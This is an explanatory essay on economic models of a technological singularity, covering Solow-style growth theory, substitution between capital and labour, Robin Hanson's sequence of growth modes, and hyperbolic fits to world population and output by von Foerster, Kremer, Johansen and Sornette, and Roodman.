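# How economists came to model the singularity, from growth modes to automation theory

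## What does a singularity mean in economics, and what did growth theory assume before 1998?

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology begins to improve so fast that past experience no longer helps predict what comes next. The usual proposed cause is an artificial intelligence that can design a better one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Aghion, Jones and Jones list the people usually credited with the idea: the mathematician John von Neumann; I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge, who wrote about self-improving machines in 1965 and 1993 respectively; and Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book put the date at around 2045.

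Economists ask the narrower questions of what such machines would do to output, wages and the division of income, and whether a model with ordinary inputs can produce anything that deserves to be called a singularity. A few economists began trying to answer with equations in 1998, when Robin Hanson started circulating models of long-run growth and of machine labour, and Joseph Zeira published a model in which capital takes over tasks from workers. Both drew on existing growth theory, which economists had developed to explain why rich countries grow so steadily.

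### Growth rates and doubling times

An economy that grows at a constant rate grows exponentially, so its output always takes the same time to double, however large it is. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the annual growth rate in per cent, so at 2% a year output doubles about every 35 years.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. Suppose an economy starts at 2% a year and its growth rate doubles whenever its output doubles. The first doubling takes about 25 years, the second 12.5, and the third a little over six. The infinite series of doublings adds up to 50 years, so output passes every finite number before year 50. An economy that kept growing at 2% would be 2.7 times its original size by then.

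More generally, suppose the growth rate is proportional to output raised to some power φ, and call the starting rate g (0.02 for 2%). If φ is zero, growth is exponential and output always stays finite. If φ is above zero, output becomes infinite after 1/(φg) years. Some models of world population have this form, as do most economic models with a literal singularity.

### The Solow model and diminishing returns

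A production function is a formula that gives output from inputs such as labour, capital (machines, buildings and tools) and technology. In the growth models that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar devised in the 1930s and 1940s, output was proportional to capital. The growth rate then equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital, so a country with labour to spare can double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. In his Nobel lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) recalls that this recipe sounded implausible to him in the 1950s, though he could no longer remember exactly why. He later gave a reason in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* (1994): if development were that easy, more poor countries would have followed the recipe.

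Robert Solow's 1956 model lets firms vary the proportions of capital and labour. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine then adds less output than the one before. An example is the production function Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour, held at 1. If people save 20% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital builds up until saving only just replaces what wears out. This happens when capital is 8 and output is 2, since 20% of 2 and 5% of 8 are both 0.4.

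If the saving rate then doubles to 40%, output growth jumps from zero to about 1.7% a year, then fades as the economy settles at capital of about 22.6 and output of about 2.8. Doubling the saving rate eventually raises output by 41%, but it doesn't produce permanent growth. In Solow's summary, the permanent growth rate of output per worker depends entirely on technological progress, but his 1956 model did not explain what causes that progress.

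If competition makes firms pay each input what its last unit adds to output, the exponent of one third is also the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital, and the other two thirds is the labour share. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) call two regularities the cornerstones of growth theory: output per person has grown at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share has stayed roughly constant. Economists call these the Kaldor facts, after Nicholas Kaldor, who described them in the 1950s.

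### The elasticity of substitution

How quickly returns to capital diminish depends on how easily capital can replace labour. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change their ratio of capital to labour when the relative price of the two changes by 1%. Capital and labour are substitutes, in the sense used here, when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

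A CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") combines inputs so that this number stays the same at every scale. With equal weights it reads

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of K × L, a case of the Cobb-Douglas function, the type used in the saving example above. Start with one unit each of capital and labour, which gives an output of 1 whatever the elasticity. Then hold labour at 1 and raise capital to 1,000.

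| Elasticity | Output | Gain in output if capital doubles again | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 1 | about 32 | 41% | 50% |
| 2 | about 266 | 96% | 97% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the one unit of labour caps output at 2, however much capital is added. Nearly all income goes to labour because it is the scarce input. At an elasticity of 2, output becomes almost proportional to capital, as it was for Harrod and Domar, and saving alone can sustain growth if it exceeds wear and tear. The labour share falls to 3%, but pay per worker still rises about sixteenfold, because labour receives 3% of an output of 266 instead of half of an output of 1.

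Most later disagreements about an economic singularity are about this number. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calls the substitutability between information and conventional inputs the key question. Trammell and Korinek read existing estimates as showing that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is at most 1 today, and their central question is whether and when AI will raise it. Estimates from past data cannot answer that question, because the machines in those data could not do most of what people do.

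### The Baumol effect

The same number matters for the goods people buy. In 1967 William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, of which farming is the standard example, tend to take a shrinking share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth take a growing share.

In a hypothetical country, 100 workers each make one unit of either clothes or meals, and people insist on equal amounts of both. Fifty work in each trade, producing 50 units of each good. Then clothes-making becomes ten times as productive. About 9 workers now make clothes and 91 cook, producing about 91 units of each. A further tenfold improvement leaves about one worker making clothes and 99 cooking, with 99 units of each. Productivity in clothes-making has risen a hundredfold, but total output has not quite doubled. The first tenfold improvement added 82% to output and the second only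 9%. If everyone earns the same wage, meals have also gone from half of all spending to 99%.

If people always consume equal amounts, the elasticity is zero. That is an extreme case, but any elasticity below 1 produces the same drift. Above 1, the drift reverses, because people buy so much more of whatever has become cheap that the fast industry comes to dominate the economy. Aghion and colleagues conclude more generally that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They apply this to automation, where human tasks take the place of the meals.

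### What counts as a singularity

Economists disagree on what "singularity" means. Hanson uses it for a jump from one growth rate to a much faster one, like those he sees in the arrival of farming and industry. Nordhaus sets the threshold at growth above 20% a year, which would double output in under four years. World product (the value of everything produced in a year, adjusted for prices) now grows at about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double.

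Aghion and colleagues instead distinguish two types of growth explosion by the path growth takes. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as in the 50-year example above. They point out that writers outside economics mix the two, since Vinge seems to predict Type II, while Kurzweil's 2045 looks like the start of Type I.

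An economy can meet one of these definitions without meeting another. If growth jumped from 3% to 100% a year and stayed there, it would satisfy Hanson and Nordhaus, but it would not be an explosion of either type because the growth rate would be constant again. A growth rate that started at 3% and rose by a tenth of a percentage point every year forever would be a Type I explosion, but it would take 170 years to reach Nordhaus's threshold. We can therefore infer little about timing from a proof that a model contains a singularity unless we know which kind it is, and a finding that no singularity is near may not contradict the proof.

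### Machines and wages, from Ricardo to Simon

The worry that machines might replace people is much older than growth theory. In the third edition of *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, published in 1821, David Ricardo added a chapter, "On Machinery", retracting his earlier view that labour-saving machinery benefits every class, including workers, apart from some inconvenience while they change jobs. He now thought it was often very injurious to workers.

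His example is a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 goes to wages. In a normal year the workers produce goods worth £15,000, for a profit of £2,000. One year he has half of them build a machine. He ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and goods worth £7,500, so he is as rich as before. But after he spends his £2,000 profit, he has only £5,500 left for wages instead of £13,000. His net income is unchanged, but the demand for labour has fallen by more than half.

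Ricardo did not conclude that a state should discourage machines. He argued that cheaper goods would let capitalists save more, that these savings would employ people again, and that a country that refused machinery would drive its capital abroad. He also noted that inventions arrive gradually, whereas his example has one arrive overnight. Two of his side remarks are closer to the modern models than the example is. The first is that a farmer may get a bigger harvest by feeding horses the food that would have supported fifty men, so total output can rise while the demand for labour falls. The second is that machines often become profitable only once wages have risen far enough, which is why he thought that America, where food was cheap, had less use for them than England. Trammell and Korinek, who build a model on this second point, trace it back at least to 1962, but Ricardo had already made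 it in 1821.

Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Yet he expected no great rise in productivity growth. These views are hard to reconcile, because if machines can do every job, capital is close to a perfect substitute for labour, and the diminishing returns to capital that limit growth in the Solow model disappear. Trammell and Korinek show that output then grows rapidly unless people save almost nothing or machines are slow to produce more machines. Simon's forecast of modest growth requires one of those conditions, or some task that machines cannot do.

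Growth theorists of Simon's time did not take up the matter. Hoon (2019), in *Growth Effects of Additive and Multiplicative Robots alongside Conventional Machines*, observes that the standard models of the 1950s and 1960s did not address what happens when robots add their work to that of people. In those models, a machine is something a worker uses. Hoon finds a precedent in Paul Samuelson, who in 1988 added a robot to a classical model. The robot lasts one period and does exactly the work of one man.

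### Why economists modelled steady growth

Growth theorists neglected this possibility because they wanted to explain the data they had, and for most of the twentieth century growth in the United States was steady. A model in which growth sped up or the labour share collapsed did not fit the data.

Paul Romer's *Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth* (1986) questioned the evidence for constant growth as well as the theory. Romer took estimates of productivity growth in whichever country led the world at the time. The rate was about zero in the Netherlands from 1700 to 1785, 0.5% a year in the United Kingdom from 1785 to 1820, 1.4% there from 1820 to 1890, and 2.3% in the United States from 1890 to 1979. He then compared decades within countries. In the United States from 1800 on, a later decade had faster growth than an earlier one in 68% of pairs, which would be unlikely without an upward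 trend (p = 0.03). Starting from 1870 instead, the figure drops to 56%, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.29). How steady American growth looks therefore depends a good deal on the starting date. Four periods of leadership are thin evidence that growth generally accelerates, but they are enough to show that it isn't always constant.

Romer's theory treats knowledge as a kind of capital with increasing returns, because what one firm discovers others can also use. Growth can then speed up as knowledge accumulates, even without population growth or an outside source of technology. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) counts this work among explorations of growth rates that tend to infinity. That description fits only the production side of the model, because Romer also assumed that returns to research diminish so strongly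 that the stock of knowledge cannot grow faster than some maximum rate, however much a firm spends. If the maximum were 2% a year and output rose by 1.5% for each 1% of extra knowledge, output growth could climb towards 3% but never exceed it, which is not an explosion of either type defined above. Romer imposed the ceiling partly because, without it, consumption might grow so fast that the sum of welfare the model maximises would be infinite and no best plan would exist. He also defended it as realistic, since nobody could develop fusion power by next year, whatever the budget.

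Other models of the new "endogenous" growth theory, which tried to explain technological progress rather than take it as given, went back to making output proportional to capital, with capital now including skills and knowledge. Solow objected in 1994 that this requires returns to capital to be exactly constant, and wrote that to expect this "you would have to believe in the tooth fairy". Growth fades if returns diminish even slightly and explodes if they increase even slightly. In his example, 20% more capital yields a little over 21% more output, a departure from proportionality that might be too small to detect statistically. If a tenth of output is saved and capital starts at about a year's output, production becomes infinite in about 200 years. (In the formula given earlier, φ is 0.05 and g is 0.1.)

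Solow took the infinity as evidence against the model that produced it, and most economists continued to treat explosive growth as a curiosity. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* gives two reasons, the lack of empirical evidence and the need to assume that returns don't diminish, and quotes Nordhaus as finding "remarkably little writing on Singularity in the modern macroeconomic literature" as late as 2015. Solow's calculation is a strong argument against models that need exactly constant returns, but a much weaker one against the possibility that growth might speed up, because an economy can follow an explosive path for a long time before some limit stops it. The evidence he cited for diminishing returns also came from economies in which people still had to operate the machines.

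## How did Robin Hanson turn economic history into a sequence of growth modes?

Robin Hanson's account of economic history avoids the infinity Solow objected to. In it, the world economy grows at a roughly constant rate for a very long time, then moves fairly quickly to another constant rate more than a hundred times as fast. He calls each era a growth mode and counts three so far: hunting, farming and industry. If a fourth arrives and resembles the others, the world economy will double every week or two.

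Hanson, then a health policy scholar at Berkeley, announced the idea on 5 June 1998 in a mailing-list post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*. He made the argument in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper first dated September 1998 and revised several times in 2000, by which time he taught economics at George Mason University. The three eras were familiar, and several economists had modelled a single transition, usually the industrial revolution, as a move from one exponential to another. Hanson knew of nobody who had fitted the whole sequence to data. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, credits him as the first to study output, rather than population, over so long a period.

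### Two million years of world product

Economic historians have estimated world product only for the last century or two. For earlier periods, Hanson relied on Brad De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), which multiplies population by income per head. De Long took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer: about 125,000 people in one million B.C., 4 million in 10,000 B.C. and 6 billion in the late 1990s. Other authorities mostly give similar numbers, though De Long warned that this agreement doesn't make the numbers right.

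Income per head was harder to estimate. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra $1,165 of average world income (in 1990 dollars) was associated with population growing one percentage point a year faster. De Long assumed that this relationship also held earlier and used it to estimate income from population growth. If population grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster in one century than in another, he put income about $117 higher in the faster century. The assumption is Malthusian, meaning that population expands whenever production rises above what people need to survive.

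De Long also adjusted his figures for new goods. He estimated that about three quarters of world spending in the 1990s went on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in output per person since 1800 by four. He called this "somewhat arbitrary" and published a second series without it. The adjustment adds two doublings, which matters for any theory that counts doublings.

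Hanson used the series with the allowance but changed its oldest part. De Long's three figures for dates before 10,000 B.C. came from a single source published in 1960. Hanson replaced them with two newer estimates, of about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 B.C. This left 54 data points, only two of them older than 10,000 B.C. He expressed each as the number of people that world product could support at subsistence.

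These numbers give rough doubling times without any fitting. The population doubled about 8.6 times as it grew from 10,000 to 4 million, or once every 230,000 years, and the pace was similar before and after the 750,000 B.C. estimate. De Long's series rises almost two-hundredfold between 5000 B.C. and A.D. 1700, doubling every 880 years. Between 1950 and 2000 it rises tenfold, doubling every 15 years. Without the allowance for new goods, that last doubling time would be about 18 years.

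### A sum of four exponentials

Hanson's first model adds exponential terms together:

Y(t) = A₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + …

Here Y is world product, t is time in years, each D is a doubling time and each A sets the size of a term. All the terms are present from the start, but the fast ones are so small at first that they make no difference for a long time. The total growth rate is the average of the terms' growth rates, weighted by their size. It therefore stays nearly constant until a faster term catches up with the rest, and then rises to that term's rate.

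Hanson chose the values that minimized the squared differences between the logarithms of the model and the data. Using logarithms gives a 10% error in 5000 B.C. the same weight as a 10% error in 1990. The best fit with four terms was as follows.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode, in doublings | Growth of world product, in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. | 7.2 | 8.7 |
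| Farming | 860 years | 4700 B.C. | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 1.9 | more than 6.3 |

A speed-up of 8.1 doublings means that farming grew about 270 (2^8.1) times as fast as hunting. The last column compares world product at the end of each mode with what the earlier terms alone would have produced by then.

Hanson calculated a speed-up for hunting by comparing it with the evolution of animal brains. The largest animal's mass has doubled about every 70 million years since the Cambrian period, and brain volume relative to body volume (raised to the power 2/3) has doubled about every 50 million. Together these rates imply that the largest brain doubled every 34 million years, about 16 times in all. Hanson admitted that brain size is not obviously a kind of world product, but he included it because an economy of human-like creatures had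 to wait until a land animal with hands and a large enough brain had evolved.

Hanson reported an average error of 1.8% for the four exponentials. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. These figures are probably averages of squared errors in logarithms, in which case 1.8% corresponds to a typical miss of about 13% and 10% to about 32%. They cannot be ordinary percentage gaps between curve and data, because De Long's series falls by 19% between 1100 and 1300 while the fitted curve rises by about 17%, and the series has other swings of similar size. The exponentials still fit much better than the hyperbola. Hanson attributed the main errors to fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years. According to a comment in the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, his paper, like most of this literature, never systematically settles how to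 measure the quality of a fit.

The mode with a 58-year doubling time corresponds to no obvious era. Hanson suspected that it was there only because a plain sum of modes makes transitions too abrupt, so the fit needed an extra term to slow the move from farming to industry. Dropping this mode made the fit visibly worse.

### Sharp and gradual transitions

His second model therefore combines modes with a CES function:

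C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The old mode is x, the new mode is y, and the power a determines how abruptly one takes over from the other. At a = 1 this is the plain sum again. If x grows at rate g and y at a faster rate h, the growth rate of the combination is

g × x^a/(x^a + y^a) + h × y^a/(x^a + y^a)

This is again a weighted average of g and h. Both weights are one half when x equals y, whatever the power a, but they shift faster around that date when a is large.

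Hanson's paper mistakenly gives the formula at a = 0, the lower end of the range, as x × y, which would make the growth rates of the two modes add up. As a approaches zero, both weights approach one half, so the combined growth rate is the average of the two. Apart from a scale factor, the formula approaches the square root of x × y. Hanson was right that the transition then becomes infinitely slow, and the mistake doesn't affect his results because neither of the powers he estimated is zero.

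With the CES function, three modes were enough.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode, in doublings | Growth of world product, in doublings | Transition power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 B.C. | 7.3 | 8.9 | not estimated |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 B.C. | 7.9 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | 7.2 | more than 9.2 | 0.094 |

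This model has eight free parameters (three sizes, three doubling times and two powers), the same number as the sum of four exponentials, which has four sizes and four doubling times. Its average error was 1.7%, only slightly better than that of the sum of exponentials. Hanson preferred it, and his most dramatic forecasts depend on it.

The powers make farming's arrival sharp and industry's gradual, relative to how fast each new mode grows. The weight on farming rises from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, or fewer than three of farming's doublings. The same rise for industry takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, or 68 doublings at industry's full speed. Hanson explained the difference by saying that farming substituted for hunting, because the two competed for land and labour, while industry and farming complemented each other. Better farming, he argued, freed workers for factories,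 and industrial technology improved farms. He drew the line between substitutes and complements at a power of 1. By the definition based on elasticity, a power of 0.094 means an elasticity of about 1.1, which would make farming and industry weak substitutes.

The late date for industry puzzled early readers. Hal Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, responded to a draft that put the date at 2019 by asking whether agriculture could still be larger than industry. He also doubted that industry could keep doubling every 6.3 years and thought 15 more realistic. Hanson replied the same day that the growth rate halfway through a transition is only about half its final value, so a doubling time of 15 years over the previous half-century was consistent with an eventual 6.3. He promised to look further into the question about agriculture, and in the May 2000 version he conceded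 that much of the non-farming economy must belong to the "old" mode if the date is to make sense.

The CES model is better understood as a description of how the growth rate changed than as a division of the economy into two parts. When industry's weight reaches 10%, around 1806, the formula makes the industrial term less than a ten-billionth of the farming term. If that term were a sector of the economy, it would have produced a few dollars' worth of goods a year.

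### Why a new mode needs an economy of a certain size

Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth didn't start earlier is that a growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. His essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, which Finney (2004) reposted to another mailing list, gives examples. Human culture may have needed large enough brains, farming a dense enough population of hunters, and industry a large enough number of farmers. Hanson doesn't count fire, writing, printing or electricity as separate modes. He treats them as part of the growth that an existing mode produces, because none of them visibly changed its rate.

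Many things grow faster than the economy for a while, and almost all slow down once the size of the economy limits them. A new growth mode begins when a rare exception reorganises the economy and raises total growth to its own rate. Hanson looked for processes that were growing at the industrial mode's rate before the economy as a whole was. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world product took around a century to double. The number of important discoveries doubled every 20 years, and the number of American engineers every 10. This suggested to him, "though only weakly", that industry's real novelty was a network of specialists spreading knowledge.

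A minimum scale explains why transitions might depend on the size of the economy rather than the date, but it doesn't explain why the thresholds would be evenly spaced. Hanson also mentions a random version that does suggest a spacing. In it, the number of chances to discover a new mode is proportional to the size of the economy. Farming grew about 245 times as fast as hunting, so it spent about 1/245 as many years at any given size. If discoveries were equally difficult, the economy had to double about 7.9 times, growing 245-fold, before the next one was as likely. The fitted figure for farming is 7.6 doublings. By the same reasoning, industry should have given way after about 7.2 doublings, but it had already passed nine by 2000.

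### Forecasting the next mode

To forecast, Hanson treated past transitions as samples from a distribution that does not change over time. The new doubling time is then industry's 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks, divided by one of the past speed-ups:

- the step from brain growth to hunting (about 155 times) gives 2.1 weeks
- hunting to farming (about 245 times) gives 1.3 weeks
- farming to industry (about 145 times) gives 2.3 weeks

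An economy that doubled every two weeks would double 26 times in a year and grow about 67-million-fold. Hanson called the result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". He based it on three samples, one of which concerns animal brains. His sum of four exponentials gives a much wider range of doubling times for the same history, about 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, because it also includes the smaller speed-ups before and after the unnamed mode.

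The timing depends on what one assumes to be similar across modes. One possibility is that each mode raises world product by a similar factor. Another is that each mode doubles a similar number of times while it dominates. In the CES model farming dominated from 4856 B.C. to 2020, long enough for about 7.6 doublings. The same number of 6.3-year doublings after 2020 leads to 2067. Hanson's sample dates were:

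| Model and assumption | Dates from earlier economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four exponentials, similar growth of world product | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| CES, similar growth of world product | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, similar number of doublings while dominant | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of these dates had passed before he wrote the May 2000 version. The same fitted curve can imply that the transition is overdue or that it is two generations away, so the method constrains the timing much less than the speed.

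Hanson tested both models by refitting them using only data up to 1900 and having them predict the next hundred years. The sum of four exponentials predicted that world product would grow 35-fold by 2000, and the CES model predicted 22-fold. In his data, it grew 37-fold. The CES prediction was too low mainly because the model put the transition to industry at about 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time, 6.4 years, was almost the same as the estimate from the full data. Hanson concluded that estimates of timing are less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

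The four exponentials' close match is impressive for a century that included two world wars, but it depends on De Long's allowance for new goods. Without the allowance, world product rose about 19-fold between 1900 and 2000. This does not make the CES forecast the better one, because the allowance also raises growth between 1800 and 1900 and so affects the data behind both forecasts.

Hanson also simulated the change, with a new doubling time of 2.3 weeks and a transition power equal to industry's. If the new mode first became noticeable in 2041, then by 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the two million years before 2040. In a similar path in the 2004 essay, annual growth is 6% in 2040 and barely different in 2041, then 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. The extra growth roughly quadruples each year, so a transition that counts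 as gradual by the standard of the industrial revolution would take about five years to go from barely noticeable to overwhelming. *Reality and Fantasy in Economic Revolutions* (2006) uses a simpler rule to reach a looser limit. Each earlier transition took less time than one doubling of the mode before it, so the next should take less than 15 years.

He did not expect such growth to last. Even if the economy doubled only every two years, a mode of twenty doublings would end after forty years, and he thought the economy would then meet fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most. He proposed machine labour as a possible cause of the fast growth, and in September 2000 he gave a talk to economists at George Mason that combined the growth modes with a model of cheap robots. When Finney reposted the 2004 essay, he asked how it fitted with another of Hanson's arguments. Hanson had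 argued elsewhere that the world economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer, so a single new technology was unlikely to set off very fast growth quickly.

### From months and years to days

Hanson's forecast became faster as he revised the model. In his June 1998 post, he expected a new mode within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Dividing 15 years by the speed-ups in four-term or five-term sums of exponentials, which run from about 4 to 160, gives that range. In October 1999 Finney summarised the work as pointing to a doubling time of perhaps one or two years, followed soon afterwards by a doubling time of weeks and then a singularity. Hanson (1999) replied that four past modes could not justify projecting dozens more, but that it was "probably safe to project one or maybe two".

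By 22 March 2000 the abstract contained the phrase "weeks, not years", and Hanson wrote, under the subject line "Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?", that he was "basically" predicting a singularity. The tables that Finney quoted from this version still had two slow modes before farming, with doubling times of 1,367,000 and 130,000 years in the CES model. The second mode was only about ten times as fast as the first. The same speed-up applied to industry would have given a new doubling time of about seven months.

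That slower possibility disappeared when Hanson revised the paper on 12 April 2000, replacing the prehistoric population figures and adding animal brains as an earlier mode. Every remaining speed-up in the CES model was now by a factor of more than a hundred. The narrow range of one to two weeks therefore depends a good deal on Hanson's choice of the CES function, which removed the unnamed 58-year mode, and of the new prehistoric figures, which merged the two slow modes.

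In the late 2000 version, Hanson forecast even faster growth, but more cautiously. Its abstract says that the pattern "weakly suggests" a mode with a doubling time "measured in days, not years" within the next century. The May version said that the economy "will likely see" a dramatic change, but the later one, as quoted in *A note on historical economic growth* on the blog Cold Takes, says it "could see" one, with a doubling time of "roughly two weeks or less". Cold Takes considers the extrapolation a reasonable best guess but finds no strong reason why growth modes should follow any particular pattern.

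Hanson later proposed testing his model against archaeological evidence. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reasoned that if the move to farming was about as smooth as the move to industry, growth should have accelerated gradually from around 100,000 years ago until about 5,000 years ago. A sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, which many archaeologists had proposed, would count against the model. He cited new finds as support, including evidence that hunters made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with objects typical of much later sites.

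These finds support a gradual transition, but the model Hanson fitted in 2000 has a sharp one. With a power of 2.4, most of the change from hunting to farming falls between about 6100 and 3700 B.C. Giving farming the same power as industry would spread the change over some 60,000 years, much closer to what the blog post describes.

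## Does the long record show separate jumps or one continuous acceleration?

Hanson's growth modes are an alternative to an older reading of the same record, in which growth has been speeding up all along. In the older reading, a larger population or economy grows faster than a smaller one, and history follows a single hyperbolic curve, with the arrivals of farming and industry as small deviations from it. The two readings differ most in what they imply about the present. The growth rate should be rising noticeably by now if it follows a hyperbola, but it can stay flat until a few years before the next jump if history is a sequence of modes.

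### The 2026 doomsday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, who worked on cybernetics (the study of feedback in machines and living things), published a paper in *Science* with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot under the title "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They began from an oddity of exponential growth, which is that size makes no difference to it. Two villages that each grow at 1% a year still grow at 1% when someone counts them together. But people copy one another's inventions and compete for the same land, so the growth rate of a whole population may well depend on how large it is. David Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, gives their equation, which in the notation used earlier is

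dy/dt = s × y^(1+φ)

Here y is population and s is a constant. Dividing by y gives a growth rate of s × y^φ, which is the hyperbolic form described earlier when φ is above zero. When fitted to 2,000 years of population estimates, the curve reached infinity in late 2026. The exact date, a Friday the 13th, was evidently chosen as a joke, but the curve fit the estimates well.

The fit stopped being good almost at once. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, according to Coefficient Giving. The predicted doomsday date passed last month, with the world population at a little over eight billion.

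### Why more people might mean faster growth

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a curve and a loose argument about interaction. Michael Kremer, the economist whose population figures De Long used, supplied an economic mechanism in 1993. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, set out a simple version with three assumptions:

- Income per head stays at subsistence, because any surplus feeds more children: Y/L = ȳ.
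- Output depends on knowledge A and population L, with diminishing returns: Y = Y₀ × (A × L)^(1−α), where α is between 0 and 1. One reason for diminishing returns is that the amount of land is fixed.
- Each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and new ideas build on old ones: dA/dt = B × L × A.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives A^(1−α) = (ȳ/Y₀) × L^α, which says how much knowledge it takes to feed a given population. In growth rates, (1 − α) times the growth of knowledge must equal α times the growth of population. By the third assumption knowledge grows at the rate B × L, so

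growth rate of population = ((1 − α)/α) × B × L

This is the doomsday equation with φ = 1. If α is one third, a 1% increase in knowledge supports 2% more people. Suppose a population of 500 million grows at 0.1% a year. Its growth rate will double each time the population doubles, to 0.2% at one billion and 0.4% at two billion. The first doubling takes 500 years and the second takes 250, and the population becomes infinite 1,000 years after the start.

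Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates reaching back to one million B.C. and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in line with population. Roodman reports one of his estimates of φ as 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, from data that stop in 1960, just before the slowdown. The model also predicts that among regions cut off from one another, technology advanced faster in the more populous ones. Johansen and Sornette think the differences between Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania confirm this. That evidence is suggestive, but there are only four cases, and they also differed in crops, animals and climate.

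### A critical date of 2052

Johansen and Sornette, who worked at a geophysics institute in Los Angeles, wanted to know whether population and economic data implied the same date for a singularity. They used United Nations population estimates since the year 0, De Long's world product series, which they got from Hanson, and several stock market indices, including a Dow Jones series that its compilers had extended back to 1790.

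A plain hyperbola fitted to population became infinite in 2078. Letting the curve oscillate around its trend, with swings that come faster as the critical date approaches, cut the typical error to about a quarter of the plain hyperbola's. The best fit with oscillations gave 2056 and the next best 2079. Refitting the curve to eight versions of the population data, made by dropping a few points from one end or the other or by adding one, tested how firm the date was. Seven versions gave similar results, summarised as 2052 ± 10. The eighth, which ended in 1970, gave a different result.

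The ten-year margin therefore measures how much the estimated date shifts when a few data points are removed, not the chance that the curve is right. The runner-up date of 2079 lies well outside it. The evidence for the same date in economic output is weaker. For world product, Johansen and Sornette tried only 2040, 2050 and 2060 and found that the curve described the data satisfactorily. The economic date that matches the population date, 2053, comes from the Dow Jones index. They discarded most of their fits to the index, partly because the parameters did not resemble those of earlier market crashes, and took 2053 from the best of the five that remained.

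They knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, but they answered that real systems always smooth out a mathematical singularity. A spinning coin, for example, wobbles faster and faster until friction stops it. They also argued that a peak 80 years before the critical date is close to it on a scale of 2,000 years. This is reasonable physics, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because faster growth can be taken as a sign that the critical date is approaching and slower growth as a sign that the transition has already begun.

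### Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman, who worked for Coefficient Giving when it was still called Open Philanthropy, kept the hyperbola and added chance. Loosely, his equation is

growth rate of world product = s × Y^φ + δ + random shock

where δ allows for depreciation. A plague or a lucky invention changes Y and with it all later growth. In one set of twenty simulated histories starting in 10,000 B.C., output exploded by 3000 B.C. in one and had still not done so by A.D. 5000 in others. Roodman took the mathematics from models of financial prices. He chose the parameters that made each observation most likely given the one before it, using data from 10,000 B.C. to 2019 and one figure per decade after 1950.

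His preferred estimate of φ is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and the median date for an explosion is 2047. The 95% range of plus or minus 16 years is for that median, not for the date of the explosion itself. Starting from 2019, the model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output never explodes. That figure assumes that the equation is correct and will stay correct, so it is not a probability about the world.

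Errors in the oldest figures affect Roodman's median date for the explosion less than the choice of end year does. Lowering past output by its estimated uncertainty moves the median only to 2050, and raising it moves the median only to 2043. Extending the series back to one million B.C. gives 2041, or 2060 with annual data after 1950. When Roodman stopped his data in 2000, the median was 2031, sixteen years earlier than with data through 2019.

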